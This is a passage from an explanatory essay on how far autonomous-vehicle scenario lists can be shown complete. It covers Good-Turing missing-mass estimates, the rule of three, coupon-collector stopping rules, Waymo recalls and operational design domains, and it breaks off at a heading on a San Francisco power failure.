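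Field data look reassuring when the types are broad. In *Classification of Driving Maneuvers in Urban Traffic for Parametrization of Test Scenarios*, Hartjen, Philipp and colleagues describe the behaviour of vehicles in towns as a set of manoeuvres and detect these in recordings of test drives. With a finite set of manoeuvres, the number of different ones found must eventually level off, which engineers call saturation. *Coverage Metrics for a Scenario Database for the Scenario-Based Assessment* (2024) reports a similar result for more than 200,000 scenarios in 10 categories, collected from the HighD motorway recordings. Coverage reached 100% under certain conditions.

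Saturation is useful evidence that the recordings contain enough examples of the listed kinds, but weak evidence about the tail, since a graph with ten categories can't rise above ten. A car following the truck with ice on its roof would only add one more example of "following" to the count. The same recordings might not show saturation if someone also classified the loads on trucks. The coverage paper leaves measuring completeness to future research.

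### Recalls of driverless taxis

Recall records start from failures instead of categories. Waymo, an American driverless taxi operator, has filed several software recalls with the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration, the US road safety regulator.

- In February 2024, Waymo recalled software that had mispredicted the path of a pickup truck in Phoenix. A tow truck was pulling the pickup backwards and at an angle across two lanes.
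- In June 2024, the reason was a collision with a utility pole in an alley.
- In May 2025, it was a series of collisions with gates, chains and similar barriers.
- In December 2025, it was driving past stopped school buses.

Each recall concerned a new condition, but this is only weak evidence of a heavy tail. Even if there were only ten equally likely conditions and nobody fixed any of them, four recalls would have four different causes about half the time (0.9 × 0.8 × 0.7 ≈ 0.50). If every fix worked, the causes would always differ, however short the list. The distance driven between new conditions would be more informative, but recalls are a poor measure of it because the fleet has grown quickly and companies presumably fix many problems without a recall.

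Gates, poles and school buses are also common. Koopman argues that an edge case is anything the training data lack or under-represent, whether or not people find it unusual. His team found that an early perception system had trouble detecting people in bright yellow clothing, apparently because its training data included no rain or construction zones. Some failures that seem to belong to the tail of rare events may therefore come from gaps in the training data for common ones, which more careful preparation could close.

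The Phoenix case also illustrates a problem with treating surprises as independent draws. Two Waymo cars hit the same pickup truck within minutes. Vehicles in a fleet run identical software, so if one mishandles a condition, the others are likely to mishandle it too. *Dealing with Edge Cases in Autonomous Vehicle Validation* (Koopman, Kane and Black, 2019) lists other conditions that could reach many vehicles at once, such as a blizzard, a change of the clocks, or pedestrians in Halloween costumes. The "fix it once seen" plan assumes that the first encounter does limited harm. If a thousand cars meet the same new condition on the same evening, most of the harm could come before anyone writes a fix.

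### The limits of a log

Suppose the engineers of the million-type car have logged 100 surprises, all different, after 10 million miles. They can rule out a short list, because 1,000 equally likely types would produce a log without repeats less than 1% of the time. But the log sets no upper limit on the number of types. It would have no repeats 99.5% of the time with a million types and more than 99.999% of the time with a billion, so the engineers can't tell the two apart. The difference matters for planning, because halving the risk would take 69 billion miles with a million types and 69 trillion with a billion.

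The missing mass is the total probability of all types that have not appeared in a sample. Mossel and Ohannessian (2015), in *On the Impossibility of Learning the Missing Mass*, prove that no method can estimate it to within a small percentage error for every possible distribution, however large the sample.

The proof uses pairs of distributions that differ only in how they divide probability among some very rare types. Both distributions in a pair can produce the same sample, and the missing mass is then 40% larger under one than under the other. Any formula gives the same answer for the same sample, so it must be wrong for at least one of the two distributions. Such a match is unlikely for any particular sample, but its probability does not shrink to zero as the samples grow.

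The proof of the theorem uses light-tailed distributions, whose probabilities fall roughly by half from one step to the next, so the theorem supports Koopman less than it may seem to. Mossel and Ohannessian note that a standard estimator does work for power laws. A heavy tail keeps producing types that have occurred only once, and these help to estimate the risk from types that have not yet occurred. So a heavy tail makes the unseen risk slow to remove but relatively easy to estimate. The engineers, however, don't know which kind of tail they have.

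The engineers could assume a power law and estimate α. Balocchi, Favaro and Naulet (2022), in *Bayesian Nonparametric Inference for "Species-sampling" Problems*, study a family of statistical models in which α controls the weight of the tail. They prove that estimates of α approach the true value as the sample grows, if the model is correct. The engineers can check this condition only within the range of their log. A power law might hold for every type that occurs at least once in a billion miles but fail beyond that because no rarer causes exist. A log of 10 million miles would look much the same either way, so any forecast for a fleet that drives a thousand times as far rests partly on an assumption about events nobody has recorded.

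### Rare conditions that cause no trouble

A car may handle a condition that it has never met, although the discussion so far has counted every unseen type as a danger. *Deep Learning Safety Concerns in Automated Driving Perception* states that not every rare case is difficult for a learned detector, even if it was absent during development. Some difficult cases are quite common, such as a pedestrian almost hidden behind a parked car. Koopman, Kane and Black define an edge case as one that is rare and also needs specific attention from the designers. An icy road, a low sun, heavy traffic and a pedestrian may make a very rare combination, but it isn't an edge case by their definition if the vehicle copes without special design work.

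The heavy-tail argument therefore depends on a long tail of *failures*, which a long tail of *situations* doesn't guarantee. A hundred slippery substances may count as one hazard if the car measures friction and slows down to match. The driving model that Theodoridis and colleagues retrained also became much better at reacting to animals, even though the extra training included no animals.

In the two-car example, the remaining risk depends heavily on how far each fix generalises, even if the number of situations on the road stays the same. In the original version, each fix in the million-type car removes one type, so 100 fixes leave 99.99% of the risk. Suppose instead that each fix also removes a random 1% of all types. After 100 fixes, about 37% of the risk remains (0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.37). If each fix removes 0.1% of types, about 90% remains.

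Fixes can also be less effective than they are in the example. Koopman cites a *WIRED* report from March 2026 on a school district that tried and failed to help train Waymo's cars to stop for school buses. He suspects that end-to-end learning is the cause, though he says this is speculation. In this approach, one trained system handles everything from the sensor data to the driving decision, and engineers may struggle to find the training data that will correct a bad behavior. If he is right, even a short list of known failures may take a long time to fix.

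A driver can also get through a surprise without understanding it at first. Koopman saw a person at the side of the road and a dog in the middle of it, and slowed down because something looked odd. The dog was standing on its hind legs, straining against a cable leash that he couldn't see. He had no rule for invisible leashes, but slowing down was enough. A driverless car could do the same, or call a remote assistant for help, if it recognised that a situation was unfamiliar. Koopman considers recognising this a huge technical challenge, because machine learning tends to be overconfident in unfamiliar situations.

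## Estimating how much a list leaves out

The engineers can use the log of situations the shuttle has already encountered to estimate how often new types will turn up, even though they can't name those types in advance. If every type in the log has occurred dozens of times, new types are probably rare, but if many have occurred only once, the shuttle will probably encounter another new type soon.

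### Counting the types seen once

Alan Turing and I. J. Good worked out the standard estimate while breaking codes in the Second World War, and Good published it in 1953. For a log of n scenarios, in which f₁ types occur exactly once, the Good–Turing estimate of the missing mass is

f₁ / n.

With 5 such types in 50,000 scenarios, the estimate is 5/50,000 = 0.0001, so about one future scenario in 10,000 would belong to a type that is not in the log.

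To see why this works, suppose the engineers take one scenario out of the log and check whether any other scenario has the same type. If none does, its type would have been new to them had it come last. They repeat this for all 50,000 scenarios and find five that pass this test. If the scenarios arrived in random order, the fraction that pass estimates the probability that the next scenario will have a new type.

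The algebra is short. Let p_i be the probability of type i. A given scenario has type i with probability p_i, and the other n − 1 scenarios all have different types with probability (1 − p_i)^(n−1). The expected share of scenarios that are the only one of their type is therefore

E[f₁/n] = Σ p_i (1 − p_i)^(n−1).

The right-hand side is also the expected missing mass after n − 1 scenarios, since each type adds p_i to the missing mass if it appears in none of them. So the estimate is right on average for a log one scenario shorter. The calculation doesn't require knowing which types are missing, how many there are, or the shape of the distribution.

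The estimate gives the total probability of the missing types, which can be very different from their number. Celin (2019), in *Data completeness assessment for real-world traffic scenarios*, divided the space around a car into 12 cells and defined a type by which cells other vehicles occupied, up to a maximum of six. Of the 2,510 possible types, 616 occurred in 23,412 observations from Dutch roads. About 75% were missing, but most of those had five or six vehicles within 15 metres of the car, which is presumably rare. The missing types could therefore make up a small share of driving.

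### How far the estimate can be wrong

An estimate that is right on average can still be wrong for the one log that the engineers have. Chatterjee, Diaconis and Holmes (2026), in *Estimating the size of a set using cascading exclusion*, prove a limit on the error that depends only on the sample size. If M is the true missing mass, then

E[(f₁/n − M)²] ≤ 5/(n − 2),

whatever the number of types and their probabilities. They note that the statistician Herbert Robbins had a sharper bound of 1/n for this problem, and that for large n the worst case is at least 0.6/n, so there is little left to gain.

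For 50,000 scenarios, Robbins's bound limits the typical (root-mean-square) error to about 0.0045, which is 45 times the estimate itself. The squared error exceeds 20 times its average in at most one log in 20, so the bound also implies, with 95% confidence, that the missing mass is below 0.0001 + √(20/50,000) ≈ 0.02. The engineers' best estimate is that 0.01% of scenarios belong to unlisted types, but from this bound they can be 95% confident only that the share is below about 2%.

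The bound is loose because it has to hold for the worst possible distribution. Chatterjee and colleagues also prove a limit of 4N/(n − 2)² on the squared error when there are N types. With 45 types, the typical error would be at most 0.0003. But N includes the types that nobody has seen, so the engineers would need to know how long the complete list is before they could use this limit. Neither bound contradicts Mossel and Ohannessian's impossibility theorem, which concerns percentage errors. An error of 0.0045 is small in absolute terms but is 4,500% of 0.0001.

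The estimate also rests on only five types seen once, and a second log of the same size might easily contain two or nine. *Rarity of Singletons Matters* (Vipulanandan, Premaratne and Sarkar, 2026) calls this sensitivity "fragility" and proposes a correction that pulls the estimate towards 0.5, more strongly when types seen once make up much of the observed probability. In the paper's tests on artificial distributions, with samples of 25 to 1,000, the correction did about as well as Good–Turing and better than three other estimators. With the paper's settings, it would raise the shuttle's estimate only from 0.0001 to 0.00011, so it matters little for a log this large.

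A second log allows a much tighter guarantee. The engineers freeze the list and then collect n fresh scenarios. If u is the total probability of all types not on the frozen list, the chance that none of them appears is (1 − u)ⁿ. This chance falls to 5% when u is about 3/n, because ln 0.05 ≈ −3. So if no unlisted type appears in n fresh scenarios, the engineers can be 95% confident that u is below 3/n. Statisticians call this the rule of three. With 50,000 fresh scenarios, the limit is 0.00006. If one scenario of an unlisted type appears, the limit rises to about 4.7/n. The engineers can add the new type to the list, but they need another fresh sample to claim 3/n for the longer list.

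### The coupon-collector test

*Did We Test All Scenarios for Automated and Autonomous Driving Systems?* (Hauer, Schmidt and colleagues, 2019) applies this kind of reasoning to driving. It takes its rule for when to stop collecting data from the coupon collector's problem, the problem of how many football stickers a collector must draw at random to complete an album.

The usual solution requires the probability of every scenario type, including the missing ones. Hauer and colleagues avoid this by adding one imaginary type with probability p_new and scaling down the probabilities of the known types so that the total is still 1. A computer then draws types at random until every type, including the imaginary one, has appeared at least once. After many runs, the analyst sets S to the number of draws that was enough in 95% or 99% of them. If the real log contains more than S scenarios and no new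 type has appeared, the list counts as complete for that p_new.

One example in the paper is a log of 50,000 motorway scenarios of 45 types. For p_new = 0.0001 and 99% confidence, the required number of scenarios, S, is 46,561, so data collection can stop. For p_new = 0.00001, S is 512,982, and the log is less than a tenth of the required size.

The results for a simpler list of 15 types are below, next to the values of a formula that needs no simulation.

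| p_new | Simulation, 95% | Formula, 95% | Simulation, 99% | Formula, 99% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 2,991 | 2,994 | 4,608 | 4,603 |
| 0.0001 | 29,966 | 29,956 | 45,930 | 46,049 |
| 0.00001 | 332,544 | 299,572 | 510,755 | 460,515 |

The formula is

n = ln(1 − confidence) / ln(1 − p_new),

which is the number of draws needed to see a single type of probability p_new. At 95% confidence it is nearly the same as 3/p_new, the rule of three turned round. It works here because the imaginary type is much rarer than the other 15 and almost always appears last, so waiting for the whole collection means waiting for that one type. For the same reason, 45 types need about as many draws as 15 (3,001 against 2,991 for p_new = 0.001).

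In the bottom row, the simulated value is about 11% above the formula's. The known types can't explain this, since each is at least 2,500 times as common as the imaginary one. The excess probably comes from the simulation.

The formula and the simulation differ when some known types are rare. One list has 30 city types, 15 of them with probabilities between 0.0001 and 0.0005. For p_new = 0.001, the simulation requires 46,007 scenarios, 15 times as many as the formula, because the rare known types must also appear again. That seems wasteful, since the engineers have already seen them.

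But this extra wait guards against a weakness of the formula. Suppose that 1% of all driving consists of 1,000 rare types, each with a probability of 0.00001. By the formula, a log of 50,000 scenarios is large enough to rule out any missing type with a probability of 0.0001. That conclusion is correct, but the log would still lack about 600 of the rare types, which together make up 0.6% of driving. The Good–Turing estimate would reveal this gap, because about 300 types would have occurred exactly once and 300/50,000 is 0.006. The simulation would also continue until those 300 types reappeared, which takes more than 400,000 draws.

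The analyst has to choose p_new, and the number of scenarios needed to call a list complete depends heavily on that choice. About 3,000 scenarios are enough at 0.001, but 300,000 are needed at 0.00001. Hauer and colleagues admit that a suitable value is difficult to choose in advance. Their experiments don't help with the choice, because they made up three of the four distributions they tested and took the fourth from a study that had sorted recorded American driving into six types defined by hand. The experiments test the method's arithmetic but don't show how many types of scenario occur on real roads.

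### How finely to divide the types

All these calculations take the types as given, but the same traffic can produce different estimates depending on how the engineers define the types. If they split their types into finer ones, f₁ cannot fall, because a scenario that was the only one of its type remains the only one. With a single type called "driving", f₁ is zero and so is the estimated missing mass. If the engineers record every position to the nearest centimetre, probably no two of the 50,000 scenarios will match, in which case the estimate is 1.

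Roßberg, Neumeier and colleagues studied this effect in *Assessing the Completeness of Traffic Scenario Categories for Automated Highway Driving Functions* (2025), using highD, a set of drone recordings of German motorways. They trained a neural network to sort three-second scenarios with up to nine vehicles into categories, in separate runs with 64, 128 and 256 categories. With 256 available, the network used 253. They then applied Hauer and colleagues' test at 95% confidence.

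| Categories | Scenarios needed, p_new = 0.001 | p_new = 0.0001 | p_new = 0.00001 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 64 | 3,853 | 29,544 | 296,881 |
| 128 | 29,986 | 35,549 | 301,999 |
| 253 | 35,773 | 39,144 | 296,292 |

The training data held 9,841 scenarios, so only the coarsest catalogue counts as complete, and only for the most lenient p_new. The rarest type determines how many draws are needed, which explains both this result and the earlier finding that the number of types does not matter, although Roßberg and colleagues write that the two contradict each other. A category with one of the 9,841 scenarios has an estimated probability of about 0.0001, and seeing it again with 95% confidence takes about 29,500 draws. Finer catalogues contain more such categories. At p_new = 0.00001, the imaginary type is again the rarest, and the number of categories no longer affects how many draws are needed.

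The figures are rough. The calculated number of simulation runs was in the trillions, so Roßberg and colleagues stopped at 100,000. The standard deviations are 17% to 27% of the results. They also balanced the data so that keeping lane, moving left and moving right were about equally common, which means the category frequencies are not those of real traffic.

Coarse categories have a drawback too, since they group together scenarios that differ more. The network's error in reconstructing unseen scenarios from their categories fell from 4.40 with 64 categories to 2.70 with 253. Roßberg and colleagues found no reliable measure for choosing the best number of categories. Broader categories make the list easier to call exhaustive, but a safety-sufficient list requires the scenarios in each category to share the same outcome, and they are less likely to when the categories are broad.

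*Coverage Metrics for a Scenario Database for the Scenario-Based Assessment* avoids some of this problem by comparing a list with the recordings. One of its four metrics is the share of recorded moments that fall within at least one listed scenario. For ten categories in the highD data, this share was about 75%. In the remaining moments, either no vehicle was doing anything on the list or there was no other vehicle. The metric can therefore reveal gaps that nobody has named, unlike a count of filled categories.

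Two of the other metrics measure what share of nearby vehicles play a main part in some scenario, and for how long. Even among vehicles ahead in the same lane, the first of these reached 100% only within 10 metres. The fourth metric pairs each of the ten categories with each of 18 tags, such as "truck" or "changing lane left", and all 180 combinations had at least ten examples.

But we can easily close a gap in time without learning anything. Adding the category "no leading vehicle" raises coverage from 75% to 100%. The paper points out that two categories, "driving on motorway" and "driving on a non-motorway road", would also cover every moment but might leave out the path of an important vehicle.

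### Types with too few examples

A type that has occurred once is on the list, but one example tells the engineers little about how the shuttle handles it. Pal, Bhattacharya and Singh (2026), in *Blind-Spot Mass*, therefore extend the missing mass to types with fewer than τ examples. If P(x) is the probability of type x and N(x) the number of examples in a sample of size n, the blind-spot mass is

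B(τ) = sum of P(x) over all types x with N(x) < τ.

With τ = 1, this is the missing mass. With τ = 5, it also includes types that have occurred one to four times.

Pal and colleagues computed it for recordings from wrist-worn motion sensors and for 275 hospital admissions, sorted by the first four digits of the main diagnosis code. The result was about 95% for both datasets at τ = 5. They take this similarity as evidence that poor coverage is a general property of deployed machine learning.

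The match is weaker evidence than it looks, because the 95% may depend as much on the chosen categories as on the admissions or movements themselves. For the hospital, it means that about 261 of the 275 admissions had a diagnosis code that occurred fewer than five times in the sample, which is unsurprising with so few admissions and so many possible diagnoses. For the wrist sensors, Pal and colleagues divided movements especially finely for this comparison. When they also split the 14 activities in a public data set by sensor tilt and movement intensity, they got 78 types and a larger blind-spot mass from the same recordings.

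The results also leave out unseen types. The paper presents a Good–Turing framework, but its calculations replace P(x) with the observed share N(x)/n, which is zero for any type that has not occurred. For τ = 1, the result is always zero, however much is missing.

A large blind-spot mass doesn't have to mean poor performance. Pal and colleagues split a system's accuracy into two parts,

accuracy = (1 − B) × accuracy on well-supported types + B × accuracy on the rest.

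If B is 0.95 and the system is right 99% of the time on well-supported types and 90% on the rest, its overall accuracy is still about 90%. The formula holds for any system, so B limits accuracy only as far as the system does worse on rare types, and the engineers have to measure that gap separately.

### Scenarios that arrive together

Good–Turing and the rule of three both assume independent draws, but traffic scenarios come in clusters. Suppose the shuttle's 50,000 scenarios come from 500 days, at 100 per day. One morning a water main bursts, and the shuttle drives through the flooded junction 40 times. "Flooded junction" now has 40 examples, so it adds nothing to f₁, even though all 40 come from one event.

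They can correct for this by leaving out whole days instead of single scenarios. For each day, they count the scenarios whose type occurred on no other day. There are 45 of these, 40 from the flood and 5 whose type occurred only once, so the estimate is 45/50,000 = 0.0009, nine times the original figure. The sample is also much smaller than it seemed, because it consists of 500 days rather than 50,000 separate scenarios.

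The highD data have a similar structure. To extract scenarios, the coverage study treated each of more than 100,000 vehicles as the test vehicle, so one braking lorry can appear in the scenarios of every car behind it. This is reasonable for measuring coverage of the recordings, but the resulting 200,000 scenarios come from only six locations and are far from 200,000 independent draws.

### Roads and years outside the sample

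The estimates also assume that future scenarios come from the same distribution as the log. The drivers in Celin's data followed one fixed 46 km route near Amersfoort, in daytime and dry weather. Even a missing mass of zero under those conditions would not show how often a car meets an unlisted situation in snow. Hauer and colleagues give the example of data from flat country, which are unlikely to reveal mountain scenario types however long collection continues.

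The shuttle's engineers can deal with much of this by sampling every junction in every season and at every hour, but they can't sample next year. If electric scooters arrive in the town in spring, a log from the winter contains no trace of them, and their coming arrival did not raise f₁. Reliability engineers have models for rates that change over time. JHP's *Partnerspezifischer Schlussbericht* (2025), a German consultancy's project report, lists one of these, the Crow-AMSAA model, among its methods and describes applying a reliability method to undiscovered scenarios. A model of changing rates can follow a trend in the data, but a new kind of vehicle may appear without one.

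Forecasts become unreliable even if nothing changes. The Good–Toulmin formula, a relative of Good–Turing, predicts how many new types will appear in a further t × n scenarios as

t f₁ − t² f₂ + t³ f₃ − …,

where f₂ is the number of types seen twice, and so on. It works well up to t = 1, when the log doubles. For a log that will grow by ten times its present size, t is 10. Each type seen once then adds 10 to the forecast, each type seen twice subtracts 100, and each type seen three times adds 1,000, so one more sighting of a rare type can change the forecast completely. Chatterjee and colleagues conclude that long forecasts need extra assumptions about the distribution. A manufacturer that plans to go from ten test shuttles to a thousand needs exactly such a forecast.

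### Software that never reports anything new

A person or a program has to notice that a scenario is new. Roßberg and colleagues' network assigns each scenario to the category with the nearest numerical code, however far away that code is. It would put a horse on the motorway into one of its 64 categories, and the scenario would be logged as another example of a familiar type. The network also receives only the positions and speeds of vehicles, so it could not detect ice on a truck's roof even with finer categories.

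If the software flags only a share q of the unlisted scenarios as new, the limit from the rule of three rises from 3/n to 3/(qn). With q = 0.1 and 50,000 fresh scenarios, the limit rises from 0.00006 to 0.0006. The engineers could estimate q by deleting a known type from the list, retraining the software and checking how often it flags scenarios of that type. This may overestimate q, because types that nobody has thought of may be harder to notice than the deleted one.

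Mistakes in the other direction inflate the estimate. If the software wrongly reports one scenario in 1,000 as a new type, a log of 50,000 contains about 50 false types, most of them seen once. Added to the five real ones, they would raise the estimate from 0.0001 to about 0.001. A person can review these roughly 55 cases and remove the false ones, so this error is much easier to correct than the error of filing a horse as a car.

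### From frequency to harm

A missing mass of 0.0001 measures how often unlisted conditions occur, but a risk-bounded list needs a limit on the harm they cause. The estimate gives a harmless condition, for example a brass band on the pavement, the same weight as a child on a sledge. Pal and colleagues offer a version of blind-spot mass that multiplies the probability of each type of condition by a weight for its consequences. In their illustration, a fall has a weight of 1 and climbing stairs has a weight of 0.6. This works for types that have occurred a few times, but nobody can assign a weight to an unseen type.

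Suppose the shuttle meets 60 scenarios an hour. With a missing mass of 0.0001, it meets an unlisted type of scenario 0.006 times an hour, or about once a week if it runs day and night. If one such encounter in 1,000 killed someone, there would be 6 deaths per million hours. That is 600 times a limit of one death in 100 million hours, even though the list covers 99.99% of the scenarios the shuttle meets.

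The engineers could ignore types and apply the rule of three to deaths. If fatal accidents happen independently and at a constant rate, T hours without one give a 95% upper limit of 3/T per hour. For a limit of 1 in 100 million per hour, T must be 300 million hours. A fleet of 100 shuttles running day and night covers 876,000 hours a year and would need about 340 years. With 10,000 shuttles it would take a little over three years, but the public would be riding in them throughout. A single death would raise the requirement to about 470 million hours, even if the shuttles were safe enough to meet the limit. Every software update that changes how the shuttle behaves also makes the hours already driven weaker evidence about the vehicle now on the road.

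At an average of 15 km/h, 300 million hours is 4.5 billion kilometres. Hauer and colleagues cite an earlier calculation, based on fatal accidents on German motorways, that gave 6.61 billion kilometres.

Counting unlisted encounters instead of deaths could greatly shorten the time needed. If the engineers knew that at most one unlisted encounter in 1,000 is fatal, they would need to show only that such encounters happen less than once in 100,000 hours. That would take 300,000 hours without one, or about four months for the 100 shuttles. With the present list, though, they would expect 1,800 unlisted encounters in that time, so they would first have to reduce the missing mass by a factor of at least 600. They also can't estimate the one-in-1,000 figure from the log, because the figure concerns encounters that nobody has described. They might be able to get it from a physical limit on the shuttle,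 such as a low top speed.

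## Restricting where the system may operate

A low top speed is one of many limits engineers can put on the shuttle. Such limits provide a strong reply to the open-world problem, because the test list then has to cover only the operational design domain (ODD), the conditions in which the makers let the shuttle run, rather than the whole world.

The engineers can also restrict the domain to fit the list. Suppose they keep the shuttle off the road at night and in heavy rain, fog and snow, and choose a route where every junction is a crossroads with signals. The list shrinks from 1,800 entries to 1 × 2 × 2 × 6 × 5 = 120, so 1,800 test runs now provide 15 per entry. The engineers must show that the shuttle drives safely in the permitted conditions, detects when those conditions end, and then stops without doing harm, but they need not show that it can drive in snow. Operators already do this.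 Marko, Möhlmann and colleagues (2020), in *Challenges of engineering safe and secure highly automated vehicles*, observe that the highly automated vehicles then in service, such as shuttles, typically kept to fixed routes or low speeds.

### How a vehicle checks its domain

Shakeri (2024), in *Formalization of Operational Domain and Operational Design Domain for Automated Vehicles*, gives the example of a vehicle that may drive only on motorways, with no pedestrians present, at up to 60 km/h. Each restriction concerns one attribute: road type, presence of a pedestrian, or speed. If the attributes take values from the sets D₁ to Dₙ, the product D₁ × … × Dₙ contains every combination of values. The operational design domain (ODD) is the subset of combinations that satisfy all the restrictions.

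While the vehicle drives, its sensors supply a current value for each attribute. Together these values form a tuple c, and a monitor repeatedly evaluates

S₁(c) ∧ S₂(c) ∧ S₃(c).

If any of the three statements becomes false, the vehicle has left its ODD and must hand over to a person or carry out a minimal risk manoeuvre. A draft of ISO 34503, the standard for specifying ODDs, defines this manoeuvre as one that the automated system starts and performs itself to reach a "minimal risk condition" (ISO, 2022). That is a stable stopped state, such as standing in a lay-by with the hazard lights on. The standard covers only the taxonomy and the format of the definition (ISO, 2023), so manufacturers can use it to write an ODD but not to design the monitor.

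The manoeuvre may have to begin after the vehicle has left its domain. Suppose the shuttle's ODD excludes icy roads, but the shuttle detects ice only when its wheels start to slide. It then has to brake on ice, so the engineers still have to test it on ice unless it can recognise the danger earlier, for example from a thermometer and a weather forecast. The *OpenODD Concept Paper* from ASAM, a car-industry standards association, includes tests at the edges of the domain among the intended uses of a machine-readable ODD.

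### Conditions that nobody mentioned

The draft of ISO 34503 allows statements that include a condition, exclude it, or make it depend on another condition. An attribute that appears in no statement needs a default, and ASAM describes two. In permissive mode, anything the specification doesn't exclude is inside the ODD, while in restrictive mode, anything it doesn't include is outside. Developers can choose one mode for the whole specification or a separate one for each attribute, according to *Toward an Agricultural Operational Design Domain* (2025).

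Published work differs on whether a specification allows conditions it doesn't mention. Shakeri makes a "permissive assumption", under which a specification that doesn't mention road types allows all of them. *Formalizing Operational Design Domains with the Pkl Language* (2025) supports only the restrictive mode for now, which excludes anything not explicitly allowed. ASAM proposes a mixture of the two, and warns that a permissive specification that leaves out lane width implies that the vehicle can use any lane in the ontology, even one 1.5 metres wide.

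The restrictive mode makes the closed-world assumption an operating rule, so any condition not listed as permitted is forbidden. This is the safer default. If the engineers forget to mention fog, the shuttle loses a few working days under the restrictive rule, whereas under the permissive rule it drives in fog without having been tested in it.

However, both modes apply only to conditions in the ontology. Suppose the shuttle's ontology includes dry weather, light rain and fog but has no term for glare, and the specification explicitly permits only dry weather and light rain.

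| Condition | In the ontology? | In the specification? | Permissive mode | Restrictive mode |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Light rain | Yes | Permitted | Inside | Inside |
| Fog | Yes | Not mentioned | Inside | Outside |
| Dry weather with low sun in the camera | Only as dry weather | Permitted as dry weather | Inside | Inside |

ASAM wants every specification to place each attribute of the ontology inside or outside the ODD, but acknowledges that the ontology itself "can never be exhaustive". The official lists keep growing. Two years after ISO published its standard, the British standards body BSI added attributes for types of motor vehicle and vulnerable road users in *Operational design domain. Implementation of BS ISO 34503:2023. Guide* (2025).

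If the engineers extended the restrictive rule to everything outside the ontology and applied it literally, the shuttle could never operate. Every real situation has some characteristic that nobody listed, such as the colour of the bus shelter, so no situation would be inside the ODD.

A more practical version would stop the shuttle only for *objects* that fit no entry. The "anything else" entry would then be useful, because the engineers would only have to show that the shuttle recognises a horse as unlisted and stops, not test how it drives past one. At the earlier rate of 0.006 unlisted encounters an hour, a detector that catches 90% of them would leave only 0.0006 an hour undetected. But if the shuttle met 60 ordinary scenarios an hour and the detector raised a false alarm in one in 1,000 of them, the shuttle would stop about once every 15 hours, and 11 of every 12 stops would be unnecessary.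 Whether that is tolerable depends on how safe it is to stop.

California regulation currently focuses on making the ODD public. A company applying to run driverless taxis there must give the California Public Utilities Commission a statement and map of the ODD that the state's Department of Motor Vehicles has approved. In January 2026 the Commission asked companies whether it should extend its disclosure rules to pilot services and to later changes of an ODD. Waymo (2026) answered no to both, partly because the Department already publishes a description of each company's ODD. Disclosure shows outsiders which conditions a company has listed, but it does not settle how to treat a condition the company left out.

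### What a restriction leaves in

The main objection to the whole reply extends the argument about missing words:

1. An ODD specification is a finite set of statements about listed attributes.
2. Each new statement removes the situations in which some listed attribute has a forbidden value.
3. The remaining situations can still differ in an unlisted property on which the shuttle's safety depends, such as the height of the sun.
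4. The monitor calculates only with the listed attributes, so it gives the same answer whether the shuttle is safe or not.

Narrowing the domain therefore doesn't guarantee a safety-sufficient list, however many statements the engineers add. But restrictions can remove many unlisted dangers, because these often occur alongside listed conditions. A ban on driving in snow also avoids sledges, snowploughs and slush on the lenses, whether or not anyone has thought of them. A speed limit reduces the harm from hitting any obstacle, known or unknown, since halving the speed cuts the energy of an impact to a quarter. The engineers still have to measure how much danger remains, because the specification doesn't show it.

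The monitor can fail to check even the attributes that are listed. Shakeri notes that a vehicle may have no detector for smoke, so it can't enforce a ban on driving in smoke. One of ASAM's examples defines heavy rain as more than 5 millimetres an hour with droplets larger than 1 millimetre, and few vehicles are likely to carry an instrument that measures droplets. Classification errors can also cause the monitor to miss a violation. According to *Deep Learning Safety Concerns in Automated Driving Perception*, detectors whose training data contain no electric scooters would generally classify a scooter rider as a pedestrian. If the ODD permits pedestrians, the monitor then reports no violation.

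The same paper, by engineers at Bosch, calls the problem the "highly limited specifiability" of the ODD. A description of a junction for a camera-based detector has to include colours and textures, which a description for planning a route through it can ignore. The possible combinations of pixels are practically infinite, so engineers have to describe the ODD more coarsely. The paper concludes that determining all the relevant properties is practically impossible. It recommends using the ODD to decide where and when to record data on real roads, so that the recordings pick up details nobody specified. This is sensible, but the recordings will contain such details only about as often as they occur at the chosen places and times.

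Marko and colleagues make the stronger claim that it is "inherently impossible" to define an ODD that describes every situation the vehicle must cope with. They concede that engineers can identify the relevant conditions on highways with high confidence, but expect a small chance of surprises even there. They also argue that anything physically possible can happen, so every division of the surroundings into relevant and irrelevant parts is wrong. This conclusion goes too far, because omitting a condition matters only if that condition occurs and affects safety.

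The highway examples include cyclists and pedestrians, who are legally banned from highways. They pose a different kind of problem from glare, because every driving ontology can include them and a monitor can check for them. Designers overlook them only if they assume that a legal ban is enough to keep people off the highway.

### Fences, platform doors and separate tracks

It is easy to confuse a ban on pedestrians with their absence. The wording of Shakeri's example restricts the vehicle to motorways "where pedestrians are prohibited", but the formula requires that no pedestrian be present. If the driver of a broken-down car walks across the carriageway, the vehicle is still inside its ODD according to the wording and has to cope with him. According to the formula, it has left its ODD and has to notice this and stop. The engineers have to test it with pedestrians in either case.

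A fence doesn't need to classify what it keeps out. It stops a horse, a motorised suitcase and a vehicle that nobody has invented yet, as long as they can't get over, under or through it. Physical barriers can therefore remove dangers that are missing from the ontology, which a written specification can't do directly, although each barrier stops only certain things.

| Barrier | Mostly keeps out | Does not keep out |
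|---|---|---|
| Fence around a freight yard | Passers-by, cyclists, private cars, large animals | Weather, low sun, birds, dropped cargo, staff and visiting lorries |
| Controlled gates at a mine | Public traffic | Dust, mud, falling rock, the mine's own workers and vehicles |
| Platform doors in a metro station | People and luggage that would fall from the platform | Smoke, water, objects already in the tunnel |
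| Railway track without level crossings | Road traffic | Trespassers, small animals, fallen trees, floods, leaves on the rails |

Low sun shines over any fence, so a fenced yard would not have protected the shuttle from glare. A roof or a tunnel would have, and would also keep out most of the weather. Operators must also open the gates to let in useful things, such as a contractor's van, and a ladder can fall off the van inside the yard just as it can on the street.

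Barriers at least shorten the remaining list. In *Probabilistic Modelling of Operational Design Domains*, Wiesbrock (2026) applies this to automatic trains, whose tests can concentrate on the clearance gauge, the area close to the track. He considers this area easier to describe than a road, so he simplifies a standard model of driving scenes. The train must still locate and categorise everything inside the gauge. On an open line, that could include anything that falls, blows or walks onto the track.

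A town can't fence off its junctions for the shuttle without closing them to everyone else. The shuttle's makers could ask for a separate lane with kerbs, but cyclists, pedestrians and ambulances would still have to cross it. For most road vehicles, the operational design domain (ODD) remains largely a written restriction, backed by a monitor and a fallback.

### The San Francisco power failure

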